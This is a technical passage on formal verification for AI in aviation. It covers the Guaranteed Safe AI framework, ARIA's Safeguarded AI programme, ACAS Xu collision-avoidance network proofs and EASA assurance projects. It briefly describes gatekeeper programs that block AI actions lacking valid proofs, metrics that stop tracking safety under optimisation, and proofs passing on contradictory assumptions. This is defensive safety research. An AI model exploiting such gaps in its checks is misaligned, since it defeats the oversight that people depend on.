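| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Hand-written logic that covers safety comprehensively |
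| Verifier | Shows how far the AI meets the specification within the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proved limit on the probability of failure |

Engineers need a world model to prove claims about outcomes, such as how far apart two aircraft will be half a minute after a network gives its advice. Without one, they can prove only how the network's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that it always advises a climb when another aircraft is just below. The model can include probabilities where there is evidence for them. Elsewhere, it can list everything that might happen without assigning probabilities, and the proof then has to hold for every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since they doubt that a model of it could be both accurate and understandable.

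When the verifier succeeds, it issues a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but the program that checks it needs only a few hundred lines of code.

### Keeping two aircraft apart

Suppose that a small neural network advises the pilot of one aircraft whether to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. A simple world model might make four assumptions:

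- The two aircraft will pass over the same point on the ground in 35 seconds.
- The pilot's aircraft is flying level, between 0 and 300 feet higher than the intruder.
- When the network advises a climb, the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) for as long as the advice stays the same.
- The intruder may climb or descend at any rate up to 8.3 feet per second (500 feet per minute), and may change its rate at any time.

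The specification is that the aircraft must be at least 300 feet apart in height when they pass.

The verifier first works out what happens if the network keeps advising a climb. In the worst case, the intruder starts at the same height and climbs the whole time. The height difference h after 35 seconds is then

h(35) ≥ 0 + 25 × 30 − 8.3 × 35 ≈ 458 feet

which is more than enough. The verifier must also show that the network really does keep advising a climb. While the pilot is reacting, the intruder can climb about 42 feet, so the pilot's aircraft may briefly be the lower of the two. A network that has learned to steer away from the intruder might switch its advice to "descend" at that moment, and the calculation would no longer apply. The proof about the network therefore has to cover every height difference that can arise, from −42 feet to about 1,342 feet, at every moment of the 35 seconds.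 Engineers could not read this range off the network, because it follows from the world model. An algorithm that verifies networks would then check that the advice is "climb" throughout the range.

The certificate could consist of that result and a lower limit on h for each second. The limit falls by 8.3 feet per second during the reaction time and rises by 16.7 feet per second afterwards. A checker confirms that the limit holds at the start, that if it holds at one second no permitted manoeuvre can break it before the next, and that the limit ends above 300 feet.

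This would prove that the aircraft pass safely whatever the intruder does within the model, which no test campaign could establish. But an intruder outside the model, climbing steadily at about 1,290 feet per minute, an ordinary rate for an airliner, could be at the same height when the aircraft pass. If the pilot takes 12 seconds to react instead of 5, the separation can fall below 300 feet. The proof also assumes that the altitude readings are right and that the installed code behaves like the network the verifier analysed, and the specification does not mention a third aircraft overhead.

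The proof therefore supports one of the four claims that "proved safe" tends to combine, namely that the model satisfies a property. That property is closer to safety than a property of the network's outputs alone. The world model also specifies what "the world matches the assumptions" would have to mean, but it provides no evidence that the world matches them.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, the proved behaviour will occur with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the example, n is 35 and each step lasts one second. Suppose an aircraft has one such encounter in every 1,000 flight hours, and that passing too close counts as catastrophic. To keep the rate of catastrophic events below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability of passing too close must be below 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so ε can be no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per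 second. To show this from data alone with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million independent encounters without any departure from the model.

That figure is conservative, since many departures would do no harm. Even with the proof, statistical work is still needed, but on the behaviour of pilots and traffic instead of on the network. This may be an improvement, because recordings of ordinary traffic could supply much of the data, and the same data would serve for every later version of the network.

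### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so flawless software would leave about 80% of the risk.

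Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who now runs the ARIA programme, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be true but not exact. It should be a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and probably more. The assumption about the intruder is an example, because it does not require anyone to predict what the intruder's pilot will do, as long as the real rate of climb stays within the assumed range.

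A wider range is more likely to include what the intruder actually does, but less can be proved from it. If the intruder can climb at 1,000 feet per minute, the guaranteed separation falls from 458 feet to 167, which does not meet the specification. If it can climb at 1,500 feet per minute, as fast as the pilot's own aircraft, no amount of extra warning helps, because the intruder can match the climb and stay at the same altitude. Existing collision-avoidance systems deal with this by coordinating the two aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. A world model could include this coordination, but the proof would then depend on the radio link working and both pilots complying.

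In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools and attended the workshop where the framework took shape, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. This seems too pessimistic for aircraft, because manufacturers document how fast an aircraft can climb and turn, and engineers have already written world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains that science understands well, and that it fits less well where the outcome depends on what individual people do. An encounter between two aircraft involves some of each, since aircraft performance is well understood but the other pilot's behaviour is the weak part of the model.

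Ammann also points out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Writing them down in a world model at least lets an authority challenge them one by one. Software on board can watch for departures from the model and hand over to a backup controller when it finds one. The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring is a way to find out whether the condition holds. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that such monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. In the example, a monitor could raise an alarm when the intruder exceeds 500 feet per minute, although there might be little time left to act.

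### Incomplete specifications and large networks

The specification in the example would permit a climb into a third aircraft. Engineers can add a requirement to rule this out, but only if someone thinks of the case. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a measure may track safety well in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. ARIA concedes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions about the underlying computer may fail in use. The agency therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack the software that its own projects have verified.

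Proponents answer that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is easy to state a minimum separation between aircraft, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft. Aviation has an advantage over most fields because applicants already have to list failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment. That list is a starting point for a specification, though it may have gaps.

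Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, agrees that direct proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Omohundro would instead have the AI submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple gatekeeper program would check the proof and block the action if the check failed, so nobody would have to verify the network itself.

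In flight, this would require the AI to produce a proof within seconds. The system would also need a safe fallback for when the gatekeeper rejects a proposal, since an aircraft cannot stop and wait. However, networks with only a few numerical inputs, like the one in the example, can be small enough for direct proof.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and current or near-future AI in general to argue that it is necessary. This is a serious problem for ARIA's original ambition, but it matters less in aviation, where a function can be narrow and still need very strong evidence.

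### ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity

ARIA first divided the programme into three technical areas. "Scaffolding" was to produce a language and platform for writing world models and checking certificates. "Machine learning" was to use frontier AI to help experts build the models and to train verifiable systems. "Applications" was to try out the results. Nine teams had funding for work in this area by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

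In November 2025 ARIA stopped looking for an organisation to do the machine-learning work, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to the scaffolding work, now called "tooling". It later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

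One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, was that the original plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had proved wrong. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

These reasons do not count against the framework, but the cancelled call was the part of the programme closest to aircraft. Existing application projects will continue until their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to transport and other physical systems as the tools mature. With about a year left, the programme seems unlikely to test a world model on anything as demanding as an airworthiness claim.

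Most of the tooling is still at the research stage. The theory page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed 22 projects in August 2026, 15 of them active. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects in May and had chosen eight by October. It planned the work in eight-week cycles, in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, attackers try to break it for a week, and the team reviews the results in the last week. In early December, ARIA was still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

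### What AI-written proofs change

The emphasis on tooling rests on the assumption that AI will make proofs easy to produce. Until recently, they took a great deal of work. ARIA reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. In a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, a language for writing proofs.

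Finding a proof means searching a vast number of candidates, which AI does well. ARIA expects that as models improve, it will become possible to formally verify much larger systems.

An authority would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate program would check it. This should make verification much cheaper, but people still have to decide what to prove and which assumptions to make. In the two-aircraft example, the proof is easier than deciding whether 300 feet is enough and whether intruders really stay below 500 feet per minute. Those decisions require operational experience and traffic data. If proving accounts for half the cost of an assurance effort, even free proofs cannot reduce the total by more than half.

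Proofs that take little effort can still help with validation indirectly, because engineers can repeat them under many different assumptions and see where they fail. In the example, the specification holds until the intruder's rate of climb reaches about 770 feet per minute. Engineers can then use traffic recordings to check how often intruders climb faster than that, which is a more specific question than whether the world model is good enough. AI can also suggest cases that the specification has missed, though nobody can be sure that it has found them all.

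If the assumptions in a world model contradict each other, a verifier can prove anything about the system, including that it never causes a collision. The checker will accept the proof because each step is valid. A person who spends months on a proof has a fair chance of noticing the contradiction, but when agents write thousands of pages that nobody reads, reviewers need a separate check that the assumptions can all be true at once.

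Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the tooling budget goes to helping people write and audit them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn formally analysable world models from experience and refine them as they act. Under current draft rules, an aircraft system would have to finish this refinement before flight, and somebody would still have to validate the learned model.

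### What an aviation applicant could use today

None of the programme's published outputs can yet support an airworthiness claim for a neural network. The theory projects are defining languages, but an applicant would need finished tools whose results an authority accepts. *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) describes open-source tools already available from the company HASH, including a database and an editor for models of concurrent processes. HASH's pilots are in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains, and the company is looking for partners in other industries. Ammann lists aircraft flight dynamics and airspace management as possible applications, but ARIA is currently focusing on tooling and cybersecurity instead.

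The cybersecurity projects may produce something useful sooner. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. New components of this kind could protect the conventional software around a neural network. DO-333 already gives applicants a way to claim credit for proofs about such code, but those proofs would not show that the network gives the right advice. Dalrymple has also suggested a verified firewall for ground infrastructure such as radar and air traffic control.

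Applicants can adopt the framework's method without waiting for ARIA's software. EASA already expects them to describe the operational design domain, and a world model would add a description of how the aircraft and its surroundings change over time. Writing the assumptions, the specification and the proof as separate documents would let an authority examine each one, and would show which evidence has to come from flight data or pilots. To prove properties of the network itself, an applicant would need verification tools from outside the programme. Researchers have tried many of these tools on collision-avoidance networks.

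## Proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

Much of the research on verifying neural networks for aircraft uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which large airliners must carry. ACAS Xu suits mathematical proof unusually well because its networks are small, take in a few numbers instead of images, and have an exact specification, since designers had already computed a table of the right answers.

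### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each manoeuvre leads to various next situations with stated probabilities. A computer then worked out a score for every advisory in every situation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In ACAS Xu, seven quantities describe the situation:

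- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the intruder's direction, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, and the other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. About once a second, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

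The difficulty is the size of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. A version about 180 times smaller still exceeds 2 GB and needs at least 4 GB of memory to run, but the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. They divided the table into parts and trained a small network for each, which made running a network about as fast as looking up the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes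 the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, with about 13,300 weights. Together they occupy less than 3 MB.

The networks performed as well as the table in simulations, but simulations test only some of the inputs a network can receive, and the network could give a wrong advisory for an untested one. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about two in a million encounters like the simulated ones would go wrong.

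### How a verifier bounds a network

The hidden neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is two straight lines that meet at z = 0, and verification tools exploit this shape.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

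The method that takes the least computation is to work out an interval for each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest difference these intervals allow is 1 − 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

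Linear reasoning keeps that connection by writing each term as a formula in x. The first ReLU always equals x, because x is never negative. The second may be on either side of its bend, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU is 0. Then y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the second ReLU is x − 0.5. Then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

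In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the property. The split would not have been enough without the formulas, because the two x's in the second case cancel only when they are written out, and intervals would again give an upper limit of 1. If the property had been that y is at most 0.4, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.5, which engineers can check by running the network.

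Every split can double the number of cases, so modern tools first enclose the bend between straight lines. A ReLU is never smaller than its input, so the second ReLU is at least x − 0.5. This gives y ≤ 0.5 without any split. The ReLU is also never above the line 0.5x, which joins its two end points. At x = 0.5, this upper line allows a value of 0.25, although the true value is 0. Bound propagation carries the lines through the network, and in a deep network such errors add up from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose, the tool splits a ReLU or cuts the input range in two, then repeats the process on each part. This is called branch and bound.

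### Why some networks resist proof

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm a violation, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

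The proof turns any such puzzle into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute the clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. The network then adds the results for all n clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Inputs such as 0.5 could let the total reach n without a solution, but additional ReLUs can exclude them. For instance, when x is between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

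A tool that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and no known algorithm does this. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools succeed because the bounds usually show that most ReLUs stay on one side of the bend, leaving far fewer cases to check.

### Ten days of computing in 2017

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. The program searches for an input that violates the property. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined which case applied to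 each of the others.

Reluplex was a large advance over general-purpose solvers. It solved all eight simple test problems, each in 93 seconds or less. None of the five other solvers solved more than three, with a limit of four hours per problem. The table shows Reluplex's results on ten more realistic properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
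| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
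| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advisories are consistent within certain regions | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The successful runs took about ten days in total. The networks violated property 2 because they tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. This behavior turned out to be acceptable, so the fault lay in the property that people had written. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already shown this error, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

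Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and this arithmetic rounds its results. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires a sound method, so an applicant would have needed further evidence before using these results as proofs.

### A few seconds in 2026

Researchers now compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Each tool had about two minutes per problem. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples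 in the other 47.

PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the 45 problems that appear to correspond to property 1. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks where it succeeded. Some of the difference comes from better hardware, but the methods have changed too. The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound, and they run many cases at once on graphics processors.

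Tools can also handle much larger networks than these, at least for some properties. The largest in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems on it, but those problems concerned small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. On a set of much smaller image classifiers, for which the organisers had chosen difficult problems, the same tool solved only 38 out of 60. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how large a region of inputs the proof has to cover and how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within it.

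Verification tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. An authority cannot rely on a ranking, so an applicant would have to qualify the tool or have a separate program check its proofs. The organisers regard checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools routinely produce them, agreement between several tools is useful evidence, although tools that use the same methods may make the same mistakes. Most of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, so the applicant needs separate evidence about the effects of rounding in the installed code.

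### From good advisories to avoided collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory at one moment, and a network can satisfy such properties and still cause a collision. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It never advises "clear of conflict", so properties 3 and 4 hold. But at 200 feet per second, the aircraft would move only about 100 feet sideways in 20 seconds, while a steady strong turn would move it about 1,900 feet.

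To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the flight path and the new position becomes the network's next input. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible situations and works out every advisory the network might issue in that set and every situation that could follow a moment later. Repeating this step gives all the situations that can arise, usually with some impossible ones included to keep the calculation manageable. If none of them is a collision, the system is safe under the assumptions about how the aircraft move. These assumptions play the same role as a world model in the Safeguarded AI programme.

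Parts of ACAS X were not public, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presented two open-source substitutes inspired by early versions of it. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents. The paper used reachability analysis to verify that both were safe. This showed that closed-loop proof is possible for a learned controller, but the systems were simplified. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks keep an encounter safe from every possible starting position.

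Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the early prototype could not be proved to prevent collisions, because some encounters ended in one even under assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed advisories instantly and flew ideal manoeuvres, and that the intruder only flew straight. They analysed an approximation of the system that rounds each situation to a grid, and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them.

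This is consistent with the good results in simulation, because simulations mainly measure how a system performs in typical encounters, while a backward search is meant to find the rare ones that end badly. A collision in the analysis may mean that the network compressed the table badly, but the table's own advisory might have led to the same result. Comparing the network with the table is necessary to tell which is the case.

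### Storing the network's mistakes

Safety Nets make that comparison part of the design. Christensen and colleagues, all at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS in four steps:

1. They trained the networks on the entire table. There was no separate test set, because the aim was to memorise a finite table and not to generalise to new data.
2. They ran the networks on every grid point in the table and compared each advisory with the right one.
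3. They stored every point the networks got wrong, with its correct advisory, in a table of exceptions.
4. In operation, the system first searches the exceptions. It uses the network's answer only if the current grid point is not among them.

A bad network therefore makes the table of exceptions larger, but it does not make the system less correct. To find the smallest combination of network and table, the researchers tried three types of neuron, between two and seven hidden layers, and between 25 and 200 neurons per layer. They trained each version five times. ReLUs worked best, in three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. Training the networks to choose the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores also helped. For small networks in particular, this reduced the typical share of exceptions at least tenfold.

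The table gives the final designs. A MiB, or mebibyte, is about 1.05 MB.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
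| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks thus handle at least 97% of the points in both systems, and both systems fit into 512 MB. On a workstation, computing an advisory takes less than 0.05 milliseconds of the one-second cycle, which leaves ample time for slower flight computers.

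Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that a purely table-based system would need. By that measure, HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. This comparison overstates the savings because the 4 GiB figure is for a larger table than those of HCAS and VCAS. Since a Safety Net outputs only the best advisory, a fairer alternative is a list with one byte for each grid point, which would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The list would give the same answers as the Safety Nets in less memory and without a neural network.

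Much of the excess comes from how the researchers stored the exceptions, which took about 280 bytes each for VCAS. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which would still be only modestly smaller than a plain list. HCAS and VCAS show that the method works, but its practical value depends on much larger tables.

### The earlier version with 304,000 boxes

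The idea dates from 2021, when Damour, De Grancey and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, that version used formal verification instead of checking individual points. Damour's team divided the input space into boxes, using the values in the table as edges. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool based on bound propagation, then used the solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes it left undecided. The boxes that none of the tools could confirm became the exceptions.

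The 304,000 boxes covered only part of the problem, because the time to loss of vertical separation was fixed at zero and the two aircraft always flew at 438 and 414 feet per second. Only the distance and the two angles varied. In the two best designs, the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. The networks took up 122 and 218 MB, while the exceptions took up less than 0.2 MB. In the new VCAS, by contrast, the exceptions take up over 99% of the memory.

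### How far the guarantee extends

Both versions of the system can be described as guaranteed to agree with the table, but the guarantee covers different inputs in each. The proof for a box applies to every input inside it, which rules out inconsistent advisories between the grid points. The 2026 version has been checked only at the grid points.

In flight, the measured situation will almost always fall between grid points, so the new system moves each measurement to the nearest grid point before it searches the exceptions or runs the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed the same precaution for ACAS Xu networks. Because the network receives only inputs that have been checked, the system is guaranteed to give the table's advisory for the nearest grid point for every measurement in the permitted range.

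That point can be some distance from the real situation. In HCAS, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart. For an intruder 21,000 feet away, that gap is about 3,300 feet, so the system may place the intruder up to 1,650 feet to one side of its true position. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points, so they can give a different advisory. Simulations suggest that using the nearest point still works well, but the guarantee does not prove it. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee over continuous regions to future work.

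Neither version shows that the table is safe. The comparison very firmly establishes one of the four claims combined in "proved safe", namely that the model satisfies a property. Whether that property captures safety depends on the table, which came from a model of how pilots and intruders behave and a judgement about how many unnecessary alerts are acceptable. If the table contains a dangerous advisory, the Safety Net will reproduce it.

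Agreement with the table makes a closed-loop proof easier to obtain. Engineers can analyse the table, with inputs rounded to the nearest grid point, without verifying a neural network. Anything they prove about the table's advisories also holds for the Safety Net. Katz and colleagues had already suggested combining proofs about the networks with an existing analysis of an ACAS X table, and exact agreement would make that combination much simpler.

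Showing that the deployed code matches the model also helps. Aviation authorities accept exhaustive testing for systems simple enough to allow it, and a Safety Net has a finite number of inputs. Running all 36.5 million VCAS points takes less than half an hour at the speed of the researchers' workstation. An applicant could repeat the test on the aircraft's own computer to find any advisory changed by rounding.

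### The step to full-size tables

HCAS and VCAS leave out much of what the real systems must handle. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, although the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to about 1,000. VCAS covers vertical speeds only up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, goes up to 10,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that at a similar spacing, the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. ACAS Xa would have about 130 million, compared with 4 million in VCAS.

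As a rough estimate, if the full ACAS Xu also had 40 networks and they got the same 0.35% of points wrong, there would be 168 million exceptions. With two more inputs to record, each exception would take 21 bytes in the compact format. The total would be about 3.5 GB, seven times the memory of the flight computer. The real policy is also more complicated, so networks of the same size would probably make more mistakes.

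At this scale, however, the networks would save a lot of storage, because a plain list of advisories would take 48 GB. Larger networks or better compression might close the remaining gap. Checking every point would still be practical, since one workstation could check 48 billion points in about 11 days at the speed measured for HCAS.

### The assurance case for the hybrid controller

In 2022 Gabreau and four co-authors published an assurance case for the earlier ACAS Xu design. They presented it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. The diagram connects the formal verification results and performance measurements to the learning-assurance objectives in the draft that became ED-324.

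Christensen and colleagues summarise the main argument as being that the table is the formal specification, so showing that the hybrid controller agrees with it everywhere verifies the controller exhaustively against its requirements. The exceptions correct any remaining disagreement. Christensen and colleagues add that EASA's generalisation objective requires no statistical bound here, because the error on the grid is exactly zero.

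This is a strong argument by the standards of machine learning, because it does not depend on the training process or on a sample of test data. It works because the table of right answers existed before anybody trained a network, an advantage few other functions have. The table itself must still be justified separately, through simulations and the standards for ACAS X. Outsiders could not repeat the earlier work because its code and networks were not released, but the 2026 researchers have released both.

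An applicant would still face the draft rules' limit on criticality. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would put the function above level C and outside the first issue of ED-324. The applicant might get around this by persuading the authority that a fully checked network is only a compressed table, so conventional software assurance is enough. Neither draft offers that route explicitly, and the authority would probably want to see it work on a full-size table first.

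## European programmes for trustable AI: ForMuLA, MLEAP and their successors

Engineers could check the collision-avoidance networks against a table of right answers, but most functions proposed for machine learning have no such table. Two European projects tried assurance methods on more typical applications. In ForMuLA, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that predicts wear in bearings. In MLEAP, a consortium working for EASA tested a wider range of methods on speech recognition, damage inspection and collision avoidance. ForMuLA's final report came out in April 2023 and MLEAP's in May 2024.

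### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

ForMuLA's network uses sensor measurements recorded during flight to estimate how much useful life a mechanical bearing has left. EASA explains that only maintenance teams on the ground use the estimate. An estimate that is too low leads the airline to discard a good bearing, while one that is too high may leave a worn bearing in service.

The network is convolutional, which means it slides small filters along the recorded measurements to pick out patterns. Collins released three versions, and Kirov and Rollini (2024) offer them in *Benchmark* as a test problem for verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the versions have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 numbers as input. The largest therefore has about 20 times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network, and even the smallest has 80 times as many inputs.

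Without a table of right answers, the engineers had to write down how a sensible estimator would behave. The benchmark contains three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** If between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate should stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity.** If the measurements shift by 5% to 20% in the direction of greater wear, the estimated life should not go up.
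- **If-then.** If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in an expected range. This comes closest to a statement of intended behaviour.

ForMuLA also treats stability as a separate property. In the presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins engineer Cofer (2023) defines stability as the response to small disturbances around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). The benchmark's robustness property is closer to Cofer's definition of stability.

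Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows how to turn such a property into a single calculation. Suppose the network estimates 500 hours for a recorded input x. The engineers will accept anything between 450 and 550 hours, as long as every measurement stays within 5% of its recorded value. For any such input z, define

g(z) = max( f(z) − 550, 450 − f(z) )

where f(z) is the network's estimate. If g(z) is positive, the estimate has left the accepted range. The property holds if the largest value of g over all permitted inputs is zero or less. A largest value of −10, for example, would mean that the estimate always stays between 460 and 540 hours.

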